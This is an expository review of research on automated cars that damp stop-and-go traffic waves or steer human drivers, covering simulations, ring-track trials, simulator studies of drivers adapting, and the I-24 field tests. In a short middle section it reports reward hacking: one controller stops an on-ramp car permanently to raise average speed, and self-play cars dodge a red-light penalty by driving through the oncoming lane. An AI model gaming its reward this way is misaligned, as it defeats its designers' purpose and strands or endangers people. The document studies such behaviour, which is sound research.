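The 4% and 96% are shares of the fuel term only, because the other three terms apply just to the controlled vehicle. The penalty for braking at 1 m/s² is 0.02, the same as for keeping a time gap of four seconds. The penalty is 0.18 for braking at 3 m/s² and 0.6 for a gap outside the limits.

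The fuel term would reward the controller for burning 10 extra units if that saved each of the 24 followers one unit, because total use would fall by 14. It would also reward the controller if one follower burned more and the rest saved more than that in total, because the average does not depend on which cars save fuel.

The fuel term measures fuel per second, so a car that stopped would score well on both the fuel and acceleration terms. Lichtlé and colleagues added the gap terms partly to prevent this. No term measures travel time, and the reward leaves out drivers in other lanes and anyone behind the 24th follower.

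### How much fuel the simulated traffic saved

For the tests, the team simulated 200 vehicles, of which one in every 25 (a penetration rate of 4%) or one in every 10 (10%) was a controlled vehicle. The table shows how much the vehicles' combined miles per gallon rose compared with traffic made up entirely of IDM drivers.

| Controlled vehicles | Recording 1 (free-flowing) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (many waves) | Average |
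|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, no lane changes | 7.33% | 10.87% | 14.65% | 15.02% | 22.58% | 28.98% | 16.6% |
| 10%, lane changes | 8.39% | 12.63% | 14.48% | 13.19% | 15.77% | 18.55% | 13.8% |
| 4%, no lane changes | 4.29% | 7.04% | 9.02% | 9.23% | 17.05% | 19.96% | 11.1% |
| 4%, lane changes | 6.12% | 9.42% | 7.23% | 8.54% | 8.37% | 15.40% | 9.2% |

The bottom row is probably the closest to a real highway in the near future. Its gains range from 6.12% to 15.40%. The paper's headline figure, savings of over 15% at a 4% penetration rate, is therefore the best of six results once drivers can change lanes. (The abstract does say that it applies to traffic with many stop-and-go waves.)

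The percentage gain in miles per gallon is also slightly larger than the percentage of fuel saved. A car that goes 15.4% further on a gallon needs $1/1.154\approx0.867$ gallons to cover the original distance, or about 13.3% less fuel. Lichtlé and colleagues describe this result as a cut in energy consumption of over 15%, but the figure in the table is a gain in miles per gallon. The average gain of 9.2% corresponds to about 8.4% less fuel.

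Most of the larger fuel savings must come from the simulated human drivers. Eight controlled vehicles out of 200 burn roughly 4% of the fuel, so even if they burned none, miles per gallon would rise by only about 4.2%. This is fairly strong evidence that the controlled vehicles influence other drivers, at least within the simulation.

Lane changes halved the gain on recording 5 at the 4% rate, but increased it on recordings 1 and 2. The paper says that lane changes reduce savings but doesn't discuss the two exceptions. Removing the suggested speeds made less difference. On recording 6, without lane changes, the gain fell from 19.96% to 16.87%. Most of the controller's effect therefore comes from how it follows the car directly ahead.

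### Why smoothing costs throughput

On recording 6, with lane changes and 4% of vehicles controlled, throughput (the number of vehicles passing a point per hour) fell by about 5%. Long gaps in front of the controlled vehicles explain the loss. If cars normally pass a point two seconds apart, 25 of them take 50 seconds. If one of the 25 is a controlled vehicle that passes 4.5 seconds after the car ahead, they take 52.5 seconds and throughput falls by about 4.8%.

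Lichtlé and colleagues found that allowing longer gaps saved more fuel and usually reduced throughput further. Throughput was highest when drivers could change lanes, because they filled the gaps. Cutting in therefore recovers some of the lost road space but often reduces the smoothing.

Gap length has a similar effect in newer simulations. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, simulated learned controllers with time gaps of 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds. When they changed the mix so that the average gap rose from 1.3 to 1.7 seconds, the lane's capacity fell by 15%, from 1,773 to 1,508 vehicles per hour. But learned control doesn't necessarily reduce capacity. Replacing IDM drivers with learned controllers set to a 1.5-second gap raised it by about 7.5%.

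Lower throughput may delay drivers who are outside the simulation. If 1,800 cars an hour arrive at a lane that can now carry only 1,710, then after an hour 90 are waiting and the last of them is about three minutes late. The loss might matter less where a bottleneck further ahead limits the flow anyway. The reward does not penalize lost throughput directly and has only a small penalty for long time gaps.

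### What simulated drivers put up with

The simulated human drivers are the weakest part of this evidence. During training, they follow one fixed formula, stay in their lane and never learn anything about the vehicle in front.

The lane-change model, which the team fitted to I-24 data and used only for testing, is a modest improvement. It gives the probability that a car will cut in, based on the gap and the speed of the car ahead, and the probability that the car ahead will leave the lane, based on its speed. These probabilities don't depend on how long a driver has been stuck, and they would not change if commuters noticed over a month that certain cars always leave room. A car that cuts in appears in the gap, so nobody in the next lane has to react.

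A controller trained among such drivers could come to rely on behaviour that real people would not provide:

- IDM drivers have unlimited patience. They will follow a slow car along an empty road forever, while real drivers would overtake or follow very closely.
- A gap stays empty during training, however long it is. On a busy highway somebody would take it, and the controlled vehicle would have to brake to open another.
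- IDM drivers see every change in speed immediately. Braking sharply in front of one wastes fuel but doesn't cause a crash, as it might with someone looking at a phone.
- The same gap and speeds always produce the same response, so a controller could learn a pattern of slowing that suits the formula but would probably not work on drivers like those in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, who kept no fixed gap.

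The overrides and gap penalties rule out the crudest of these strategies for Lichtlé and colleagues' controller, and nothing in their results suggests that it does anything outrageous. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) shows how badly a controller can go wrong without such limits. It uses a merging simulation built on Flow to study reward hacking, in which an optimizer raises its score in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. The designers want short commutes, but the reward is the average speed of all cars. The controller learns to stop a car permanently on the on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic moving fast but leaves the drivers behind the stopped car unable to merge.

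Suppose 15 cars on the highway and five on the ramp are all travelling at 15 m/s. If stopping the ramp lets the highway cars reach 25 m/s, the average speed rises to 18.75 m/s, although the five drivers on the ramp never reach their destinations. The main fault is in the reward, and a reward that counted commute time would remove the incentive to stop the ramp. But the strategy also works only because simulated drivers of this kind never go around the stopped car. Researchers still use this merge as a test case, for example in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

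Optimizers also exploit accidental gaps in a simulation. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the intersection. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. A mistake in a model of people would be harder to spot than a car on the wrong side of the road, because the controller would just look more effective than it is.

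### Robot vehicles in place of traffic lights

At intersections, the influence is much more obvious to the people behind. *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) removes the traffic lights from simulated intersections and uses controlled vehicles, called robot vehicles, to regulate traffic instead. Within 30 m of the intersection, each robot vehicle chooses Stop or Go, and if it stops, it holds back everyone behind it in the lane. It decides using the waiting times and queue lengths that robot vehicles send each other, and its own view of which parts of the intersection are occupied.

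Let $w$ be the average wait in the vehicle's own direction, divided by 200 seconds. The vehicle receives a reward of $w$ for Go and $-w$ for Stop, minus 1 if the move conflicts with crossing traffic. The reward therefore depends on the waits of surrounding drivers queuing in the same direction, but not on waits in other directions. Based on the immediate reward alone, a conflicting Go is better than Stop when $w-1>-w$, which happens when the average wait exceeds 100 seconds.

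A fixed rule prevents the vehicle from acting on such a decision. The rule blocks entry while crossing vehicles are in the way. If several robot vehicles choose conflicting moves, it admits the one with the highest priority, based on waiting time and queue length. Without the rule, training did not reduce waiting times. Much of the coordination may therefore come from the rule rather than from what the vehicles learned.

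The team simulated traffic at real intersections in Colorado Springs using the city's counts of turning vehicles. At one intersection, with no traffic lights, 5% robot vehicles were enough to prevent congestion at the real demand of about 700 vehicles per hour. Without robot vehicles, congestion began at 200 vehicles per hour.

Traffic lights are a tougher comparison. With half the vehicles automated, average waits at one intersection were 42% shorter than with lights, but at the other three they were 15%, 16% and 41% longer. With 70% automated, waits were shorter at all four, by 3% to 49%. The figures for both systems include only time spent standing within 30 m of the intersection, so they exclude waiting further back in a long queue.

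The surrounding drivers are again IDM drivers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when robot vehicles are scarce, human drivers can change lanes to get around them, which can lead to congestion and deadlock. They suggest that robot vehicles change lanes or slow down to encourage people to comply. This would give the vehicles more authority over drivers, who have no legal duty to wait for them as they would at a red light. A real driver stuck behind a car that has stopped at an apparently clear intersection may also assume the car has broken down.

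### More realistic simulated drivers

IDM drivers are still common in 2026, including in simulations by Kumar and colleagues, but several groups are trying to replace them. One approach calibrates a richer formula. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) uses simulated drivers who each maximize their own utility, with settings fitted to the Sugiyama circle experiment. The same settings also reproduced how traffic changed with crowding in the later stadium experiment by Tadaki and colleagues. Checking the settings against a second experiment is a better test than checking them against the data used to fit them, but neither experiment included a controlled vehicle, so the drivers were only following other people.

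Another approach is self-play, in which copies of the same learning driver share the road and improve together. Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, trained cars and trucks this way, without recordings of human driving. They compared simulated trips with 33,398 recorded ones, using a neural network to measure similarity. The self-play drivers were modestly closer to the recordings than IDM drivers, by 13.1% on one measure of distance and 20.2% on another. On a third measure, the share of simulated trips that fell within the range of real ones, the two were almost identical (96.9% and 96.8%).

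Drivers trained purely by self-play can also learn to drive in ways that work among copies of themselves but look alien to people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rewarded simulated drivers for reaching a destination without crashing and penalized them for driving differently from a network that imitates 30 minutes of human driving. Among replayed human traffic, drivers trained with the human data caused a collision in 0.7% of runs, compared with 2.1% for drivers trained without it. They also kept more distance and took longer per trip, at 64 time steps instead of 38.

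A model trained only to imitate people scored higher for realism (0.755 against 0.725) but caused more collisions (1.6%), even with 52 days of human data. Resembling people on average is apparently a different skill from driving competently among them, and a study of influence needs simulated drivers with both skills. *SPACeR* (2025) also anchors self-play to a model of human driving, and tests both how human-like the simulated drivers are and how they react to other cars.

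A controller can also overfit to these newer drivers. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, argue that planners trained in IDM traffic can learn to exploit its regularities, and they tested whether self-play solves this problem. In difficult scenarios, a self-play driver scored 59.5 out of 100 among drivers of its own kind, 46.7 among IDM drivers and 38.8 among drivers replayed from recordings. Replayed drivers cannot give way, which may account for part of the last drop. The self-play drivers were only trying to reach their own destinations, but researchers could test wave-smoothing controllers the same way, by replacing the simulated followers after training and measuring how much of the fuel saving remains.

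The remaining difficulty is the lack of data on how people respond to unusual cars. Rahmani and colleagues say that simulated drivers lack "counterfactual validity under intervention", meaning the ability to respond correctly to events that did not happen in the recording. *DriveZero* (2026) similarly argues that rule-based and replayed traffic doesn't respond to a car the way real drivers do. It uses self-play for driving on real roads, although self-play helped little on a standard benchmark.

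*ReactDrive* (2026) presents a model that generates driving scenes. No recording contains the true response to a manoeuvre that never took place, so the researchers asked people to judge which of two generated responses was more plausible. The judges preferred ReactDrive's in 96% of 623 comparisons with other models. This is good evidence that the responses look right to observers, but a driver who has spent ten minutes behind a car that keeps leaving long gaps may do something observers would not expect. Wang and colleagues say that collecting real data on such interactions is an important next step. This requires putting a controlled vehicle in front of real drivers.

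## Experiments with human drivers on closed tracks and in driving simulators

Stern and colleagues recreated Sugiyama's ring experiment with human drivers, but added a computer that could control the speed of one car. The track was 260 m around, slightly longer than the Japanese one because American cars are longer, and it held 21 or 22 sedans, minivans, pickup trucks and SUVs. The controlled vehicle was a University of Arizona research car, which a trained driver steered throughout. A camera in the middle of the ring recorded every car's position, and a device plugged into each car logged its fuel use. In an earlier test by another team, one car in a line of five had absorbed a slowdown by leaving a gap, but the lead driver had braked on purpose, whereas the stop-and-go waves on the ring formed by themselves.

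The other drivers were university employees with safe-driving training. The researchers asked them to drive as if in rush hour, to keep up with the car ahead without passing or tailgating it, and to put particular effort into catching up whenever a gap opened. This was to stop them from smoothing the traffic themselves, so that any smoothing would come from the controlled vehicle. The instruction makes the cause of an improvement clearer, but it probably also makes waves stronger, and the same car might have less to fix among people who naturally leave room. (Piccoli, in a later summary, mentions only an instruction to keep a safe distance, which makes the driving sound more natural than it was.)

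The drivers also knew which car was the research vehicle and that it would switch between manual and automatic control. The researchers told them to concentrate on driving and not to guess which mode the car was in.

### Three ways to drive at the average speed

A car that keeps speeding up and braking in a stop-and-go wave travels no farther than one driven steadily at the same average speed. All three controls use this fact by letting the gap in front of the controlled vehicle grow when the car ahead speeds away and shrink when that car slows. The driver behind therefore follows a car whose speed hardly changes.

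The first control, FollowerStopper, is a fixed rule that drives at a chosen speed $U$ whenever the gap $s$ to the car ahead is long enough, and more slowly when it isn't:

$$v^{cmd}=\begin{cases}0 & s\le s_1\\[2pt] v\,\dfrac{s-s_1}{s_2-s_1} & s_1<s\le s_2\\[6pt] v+(U-v)\,\dfrac{s-s_2}{s_3-s_2} & s_2<s\le s_3\\[6pt] U & s>s_3\end{cases}$$

Here $v^{cmd}$ is the commanded speed and $v$ is the speed of the car ahead, capped at $U$. The three limits $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 m when the controlled vehicle is not closing on that car. When it is closing at a speed $\Delta v$, each limit grows by $\Delta v^2/(2d)$, the distance needed to lose that much speed by braking at a rate $d$. The values of $d$ are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m/s² respectively, so at a closing speed of 3 m/s the limits become 7.5, 9.75 and 15 m.

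Suppose $U$ and the controlled vehicle's speed are both 7.5 m/s, and the car 12 m ahead is travelling at 4.5 m/s. The gap is between the second and third limits, so the rule commands about 5.8 m/s. If the gap shrinks to 9.75 m before the closing speed changes, it commands 4.5 m/s, the speed of the car ahead. The rule cannot calculate a good value of $U$, so somebody watching the ring had to choose one.

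In the second experiment, a member of the research team did the same job without automatic speed control. He had practised driving this way and was told to average 14 mph "unless safety requires slower speeds". An observer calculated the target from the average speed on the previous lap, and later raised it to 16 mph.

The third control, a proportional-integral (PI) controller with saturation, needs no observer. PI controllers are standard in industry and respond both to the current error and to errors built up over time. This one takes the controlled vehicle's own average speed over the past 38 seconds, roughly one lap, as $U$. It then sets a target that is slightly higher if the gap is long:

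$$v^{target}=U+(1\ \text{m/s})\times\frac{s-7}{23}$$

The fraction stays between 0 and 1, so the target speed exceeds the average by at most 1 m/s, and it reaches that maximum when the gap is 30 m. With an average of 6.5 m/s and a gap of 18.5 m, the target is 7 m/s. If both cars have similar speeds and the gap is at least 6 m, each update moves the commanded speed halfway to the target. At 4 m or less, the controller copies the speed of the car ahead. The term "saturation" refers to these limits at short and long gaps.

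### What changed on the ring

Each run lasted about seven to ten minutes. The researchers let a wave persist for at least 45 seconds before starting a control strategy. The table compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control, across all cars on the ring. Hard braking means a deceleration above a threshold set from the uncontrolled wave in the same run.

| Measure | FollowerStopper | Trained driver | PI with saturation |
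|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 to 0.64 (−80.8%) | 2.36 to 1.19 (−49.5%) | 3.85 to 1.74 (−54.7%) |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 to 0.12 (−98.6%) | 9.50 to 2.27 (−76.2%) | 9.66 to 2.47 (−74.4%) |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 to 14.1 (−42.5%) | 21.8 to 17.0 (−22.1%) | 29.0 to 20.9 (−28.1%) |
| Throughput (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 to 2,085 (+14.1%) | 1,828 to 2,008 (+9.8%) | 1,755 to 1,711 (−2.5%) |

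The controlled vehicle was one car in 21 or 22, so most of the fuel saving must have come from the others. The run with the trained driver is the best evidence that the control caused the saving. When he went back to closing gaps like everyone else, hard braking returned to 9.43 events per kilometre and fuel use to 21.6 litres per 100 km, almost exactly the levels before he started. If the other drivers had just been getting better at driving in a circle, the improvement would have remained.

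The sizes of the gains are less certain. There was only one run per control, and choosing the best period favours FollowerStopper because the researchers tried it at several speeds. At 6.5 m/s it weakened the wave without removing it. Traffic was smoothest at 7.5 m/s. At 8 m/s the controlled vehicle's target speed was higher than the speed of the traffic around it, so it had to brake, and a wave came back. When the researchers returned to 7.5 m/s, fuel use was 16.7 litres per 100 km, 32% below the level in the original wave, compared with 42.5% below it the first time. An error of half a metre per second in $U$ was evidently enough to undo part of the benefit.

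The throughput figures are the hardest to interpret. After the researchers switched FollowerStopper off, throughput was 2,133 vehicles per hour, higher than at any time under control, even though a wave was forming again. With the PI controller, throughput was 1,711 vehicles per hour, slightly below the level during the wave and about 21% below the 2,160 before the wave appeared. A second wave formed while that controller was running and also died down.

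Throughput on a ring also differs from throughput on a highway. The number of cars per kilometre is fixed, so throughput is average speed multiplied by a constant. In the highway simulations, long gaps in front of a controlled vehicle could leave a queue of cars waiting to join, but this cannot happen on a ring because no cars enter it.

None of the three controls needs machine learning. FollowerStopper and the PI controller are short formulas, and the third control, a person with a speedometer and a helper, cut hard braking by about three quarters. A computer can measure the gap 30 times a second and hold a speed more exactly, which may explain why FollowerStopper did best, though it is hard to tell from one run of each. The influence comes from driving steadily at about the right speed. Stern and colleagues therefore list trained human drivers alongside automated vehicles as possible tools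 for traffic control.

### When people meet the same car repeatedly

The longest period of control on the ring was under six minutes. Nested planning, in which the car chooses its actions by predicting how a driver will respond, raises a harder problem because a driver who recognizes a manoeuvre can respond differently next time.

Early user studies mostly tested whether people respond to automated cars as intended at all. Sadigh and colleagues tested ten drivers in a simulator, and they mostly did. In a summary in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), Sadigh wrote that such cars can change lanes and coordinate at intersections safely and efficiently.

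Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested what happens when the same person meets such a car 36 times, with 12 encounters each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. They recruited 63 people online, of whom 45 passed a check that they had understood the task. Each watched an animation of the start of an encounter and then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten people, with an average age of about 25, drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals.

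Participants earned points for making progress along the road, staying on it and avoiding collisions, and could see their score throughout. The planner treated every encounter as a new game. Its reward and the reward it assumed for the driver were, in simplified notation:

$$r_A=-v_H-10\,C,\qquad r_H=v_H-10\,O-100\,C$$

Here $v_H$ is the driver's speed, $C$ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, and $O$ is 1 when the driver leaves the road. The controlled vehicle therefore had no destination of its own. It gained only by slowing the driver down, and lost exactly what the driver gained in speed. Its penalty for a collision was a tenth of the driver's, so the planner could choose risky manoeuvres and rely on the driver to avoid the crash.

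People often gave way at first, but by the last encounter online participants chose to pass significantly more often than in the first ($Z=-5.798$, $p<0.001$). The Wilcoxon signed-rank test used here compares each person's earlier and later choices. A $Z$ this far from zero would be very unlikely if people were no more likely to switch towards passing than towards yielding. The minus sign reflects only the order of subtraction. The change was clear on the highway ($Z=-4.583$) and at the intersection ($Z=-3.838$), but not at the roundabout ($Z=-1.155$, $p=0.248$), where people rarely yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had right of way.

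The drivers in the simulator also got further along the road in their last encounters than in their first ($t(29)=-5.952$, $p<0.001$). This test used 30 pairs of measurements from only ten people, each counted once per setting, so the separate results for each setting are more reliable. These were $t(9)=-2.4$ on the highway, $-3.1$ at the intersection and $-5.6$ at the roundabout, all statistically significant. Dividing the size of each t value by the square root of ten gives the average change relative to how much it varied between drivers, which was about 0.8, 1.0 and 1.8. These are large effects, but the sample is too small to estimate their size precisely.

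### Was it adaptation or practice?

People might make more progress simply because they get better at a driving game. To reduce this effect, the researchers had the drivers practise in each setting without automated cars until they consistently reached expert-level scores. It is also less of a concern in the online results, because choosing "pass" from a menu requires no steering skill.

Even after practising on a road without the automated car, drivers may still have been learning how to handle any car that gets in their way, whether or not it was designed to slow them down. The study had no comparison group driving beside an ordinary automated car, so it could not separate this from learning to resist influence. Oddly, the roundabout produced the biggest change among the drivers but no clear change online. Deciding not to yield and finding a better way around a car may be different kinds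 of adaptation.

I think it's still fairly likely that people learned to anticipate the car.

The planner solved a new game each time with the same model of the driver, so it kept producing similar manoeuvres. Drivers who expected it to change lanes could pass on the other side. Sagheb and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Cooper and colleagues in which robots quickly lost their influence over people in a simpler repeated driving task.

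### Making the car harder to predict

If people resist by anticipating the car, one response is to make it less predictable. The 2022 paper tries three ways of doing this:

- adding random noise to the car's actions, within limits meant to prevent collisions
- rewarding the car for following paths unlike its earlier ones
- rewarding the car for keeping the driver unsure whether it is trying to avoid a collision

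The third method adds $\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(b)$ to the reward, where $b$ is the planner's estimate of what the driver believes about the car's aims, $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy (the measure of uncertainty used in active probing), and $\lambda$ is the weight on the entropy term. Unlike active probing, this method rewards the car for increasing uncertainty, in this case the driver's.

The team paired each method with five kinds of simulated driver. Two of these imitated how people had driven in the simulator, one using their first four highway encounters and the other their last four. The third method slowed every kind of driver more than the original planner or added noise did.

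The test with real people used a drone instead of a car. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room while the drone crossed their path, 25 times with the original planner and 25 times with the third method. With the third method, the drone was less predictable, switching at random between giving way early and late. It spent significantly less time backing away from people than it did with the original planner ($t(327)=13.02$, $p<0.001$).

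The experiment shows that people yielded more to the unpredictable drone overall, but it does not clearly show that the predictable drone's influence declined over time. With the original planner, the drone backed away more in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, though the difference was not significant ($p=0.09$).

### Planning for a driver who changes

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, build adaptation into the planner's model of the driver. Besides the physical state $s$ (positions and speeds, not the gap above), the model has two hidden quantities. The driver's current strategy $z$ might be "defensive" or "aggressive". The rule $\phi$ describes how that strategy responds to the car. Both can change:

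$$a_H^t=\pi_H(s^t,z^t),\quad z^{t+1}=g_s(s^t,a_A^t,a_H^t,z^t,\phi^t),\quad \phi^{t+1}=g_l(s^t,a_A^t,a_H^t,\phi^t)$$

The first equation gives the driver's action $a_H$ from the physical state and the driver's strategy. The second describes short-term changes, such as becoming defensive after the car merges in front. The third describes long-term changes, such as deciding after several merges to speed up and block the next one. The controlled vehicle's action is $a_A$.

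Earlier methods leave out the third equation. Sagheb and colleagues show that nested planning is the special case in which the driver can see the car's upcoming actions, always chooses the best response and never changes the rule. Other methods learn how $z$ changes but treat $\phi$ as fixed.

In an invented example, a driver turns aggressive once the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. Merging scores 4 if the driver is yielding and −2 if the driver is aggressive, and staying in lane scores 1. A planner with a fixed model of the driver merges every time. It scores 16 in the first four encounters and loses 52 in the next 26, for a total of −36. A planner that has learned the rule can merge every other time, which keeps the driver yielding, and scores 75 over the same 30 encounters.

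The real planner is not given $z$ or $\phi$, so it assigns probabilities to their possible values and updates them after each of the driver's actions. It searches for actions with the highest expected total reward over all the encounters, including the value of what it might learn. This is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, because the planner can observe the cars but not the driver's strategy. Exact solutions are rarely practical, so the team used a solver that samples possible futures.

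### How well influence lasted

In a highway simulation of 100 encounters, the new planner slowed the simulated drivers more than nested planning did and caused fewer collisions. These drivers switched between following and leading by the three-in-six rule from the example, and went back to following after a crash. The planner's model allowed for this kind of switch, so the test favours it. The planner also did better than a method with a fixed $\phi$ in three other simulated tasks, one of them a driving task where the car had to get past a driver who kept changing lanes.

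The more informative test had 20 people, mostly men in their early twenties, drive beside the car on a highway and at an intersection. After about five minutes of practice in each setting, each person had 30 encounters per setting with each of three planners (nested planning, nested planning with added noise, and the new planner), or 180 encounters per person. The order of the planners varied between people. The car had the same reward as in 2022, which favored slowing the driver.

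People made less progress with the new planner than with either alternative, in both settings ($p<0.001$ for each comparison). Collisions were also less common at the intersection, but on the highway they were about as common as with added noise. Collisions matter here because an unpredictable car might well cause more of them. In the doctoral thesis *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), Ravi Pandya, a co-author of the framework, focuses on safety and looks for ways to influence people towards safer and more efficient interactions.

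In a survey afterwards, participants rated the new planner as harder to predict than the other two and said they had changed their driving more in response to it. Adding noise evidently wasn't enough to have the same effect, because drivers can learn to ignore a car that repeats the same manoeuvre with small variations, but have more trouble with one that changes its approach when they do.

The evidence that this influence lasts is weaker than the evidence that it is stronger. The main statistical tests compare averages over all the encounters with each planner, and a planner could have the best average while losing influence as quickly as the others. Sagheb and colleagues base their conclusion partly on examples from the start and end of the series, in which drivers found ways around the two older planners, while the car using the new one still crossed the intersection first after 30 encounters.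 Testing whether the new planner lost influence more slowly would have been more direct. "Long-term" here also means dozens of encounters rather than months of commuting.

The experiments involved one car and one person. Scaling up would also be difficult, because each additional driver adds another strategy and another rule for the planner to estimate. Sagheb and colleagues say it is not yet clear which simplifications would make the problem manageable. A separate question is whether a car should keep influencing people who have learned to avoid it.

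### Comparing the ring with the simulator

The ring experiments used real cars and measured real fuel, but they ruled out most of the ways drivers might adapt. The track had only one lane, and the researchers told drivers not to pass. They also asked drivers to close every gap, so drivers could not adopt a smoother style after following a steady car for a few minutes. The return of the waves shows that the effect depended on continued control, but it is little evidence of whether commuters who met such a car every morning would start to cut in front of it. Stern and colleagues expect large gaps to encourage lane changes and call for experiments with several lanes.

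Simulator drivers were free to adapt, had repeated chances to do so and were scored in a way that rewarded it, but they risked only points. Someone who races past an automated car on a screen might brake for one on a real road, so the simulator may exaggerate how quickly people stop yielding. But real drivers have far more than 12 encounters to learn from, and they can tell each other what works.

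Drivers also had more reason to resist in the simulator, where the car could succeed only by slowing them down. On the ring, everyone behind the controlled vehicle braked less, and traffic also moved faster with two of the three controls. The car's loss of influence in the simulator is therefore good evidence that people learn to get around a car that hinders them, but much weaker evidence that the damping of traffic waves would fade.

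Damping could still fade if drivers don't notice the benefit. A driver behind the controlled vehicle sees it leave a long gap in heavy traffic but cannot see the stop-and-go wave it prevented. To test this, researchers would need to have the same people drive behind a wave-damping car for weeks, with another lane available, and switch the control off on some days without telling them which.

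## Tests on the open highway near Nashville

On a highway, the drivers behind a controlled vehicle are commuters who can change lanes, cut in front of it or stay back. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can model these reactions well enough to make road tests unnecessary. The most ambitious tests came from the CIRCLES consortium, which researchers at Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers-Camden formed in 2019. Several of them had run the ring experiment in Arizona. On CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on computer-controlled machines, the consortium suggests that smoother traffic could cut energy use by at least 10%.

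### Eleven cars in one lane

The first test, in the summer of 2021, was largely a rehearsal. McQuade, Denaro and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Medium-scale to large-scale implementation of cyber-physical human experiments in live traffic*. Eleven cars drove in a line along I-24, in the second lane from the left. The third, fifth, seventh and ninth cars had automated controllers, and people drove the other seven without automation. Doctoral students with experience designing the controllers sat at the wheel of the four automated cars. Every car also had a passenger with a radio, and local police held back other traffic so that the line could reach the highway together.

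McQuade and colleagues present measurements from one run. The controlled vehicles mostly kept a time gap of 2.7 to 3.0 seconds, which is 27 to 30 m at 10 m/s. Other drivers' gaps were shorter and varied much more. The measurements include moments when a driver had switched the control off. The drivers of the two cars shown in detail each did this a few times.

This test is decent evidence that a controller trained in simulation can hold a long, steady gap in real traffic, but it is little evidence of influence on human drivers. The seven human-driven cars were meant to measure the effect on followers, yet all but one of their drivers had worked on the project, so they were not ordinary surrounding drivers. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) mentions energy savings of about 11% in connection with this test, but those savings came from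 a simulation.

### A planner on a server and a controller in each car

The second test, the MegaVanderTest, put 100 cars on the same highway during the morning rush from 14 to 18 November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the test's two-layer control system.

The upper layer is the Speed Planner, a program on a central server. It combines the INRIX speed data, which are about three minutes old, with reports that the project's own cars send every second. A jam that moves backwards at 20 km/h, as in the stadium experiment, travels 1 km in three minutes, so the planner has to estimate where the slow traffic is now. It then calculates target speeds meant to reduce fuel use and increase throughput, and sends them to the cars over the mobile phone network.

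The lower layer was a small computer in each car that combined the target speed with readings from the car's sensors and overrode the factory-fitted ACC. In the Toyota RAV4s, it could command an acceleration, but in the Nissan Rogues, which made up nearly the whole fleet, and the Cadillac XT5s, it could only change the ACC's settings, much as a driver does with the buttons on the steering wheel.

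On the Rogues, a neural network selected a set speed and one of three following gaps, roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds, and the Rogue's own ACC kept the distance. The network received a signal indicating whether there was a car within about 80 m ahead, but not the distance to it. To leave a gap longer than two seconds, the network had to select a set speed below that of the car ahead so that the Rogue fell back.

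This arrangement gave the network less control over the car, but it kept the manufacturer's safety functions in place and worked on many more vehicles. Lichtlé and colleagues simulated a controller that commanded acceleration directly, so their fuel savings do not apply to the Rogues. Jang and colleagues simulated the Rogues' version of the controller in one congested scenario with 4% of cars controlled, and miles per gallon rose by 9.1%.

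The Rogues ran two networks, one below 60 mph and the other above it. Both were trained with a reward similar to the earlier one, plus a penalty for departing from the planner's speed. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the low-speed network had cut average speed by more than a quarter, which would have made the controlled vehicles obstacles.

After feedback from drivers, the team also limited how abruptly the set speed could change. It had to stay between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the past second. A car averaging 40 mph could have a set speed from 25 to 45 mph.

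### Hired drivers, three lanes and 276 cameras

A driver sat in every controlled vehicle to steer and to take over if necessary. Of the 702 people who answered the consortium's announcement, 308 passed its checks and 170 attended a training session in person. Those 170 were enough to keep 100 cars on the road while other drivers rested.

The trainers summed up the job as SNAP, in order of priority, according to Ameli and colleagues:

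- **Safety:** nobody gets hurt.
- **Navigation:** follow the assigned route.
- **ACC:** switch on cruise control when it is safe to do so, on the westbound side only.
- **Position:** stay in the assigned lane.

Each driver then drove a practice lap of the route. During the test, they switched the experimental control on as they would ordinary cruise control, and switched it off before leaving the highway.

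The control could also switch itself off. In the RAV4 studied in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), this could happen when the car ahead braked very hard or another car cut in closely, so a commuter changing lanes could end the control without knowing it existed. The driver then had to restore a suitable gap before switching it on again, and it would not start below 20 mph.

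The highway has four lanes in each direction along most of the test section. Sixty-seven of the cars followed an "orange" route in lanes 2 and 3, and 33 followed a "yellow" route in lane 4, on the far right. None used lane 1, the carpool lane on the far left.

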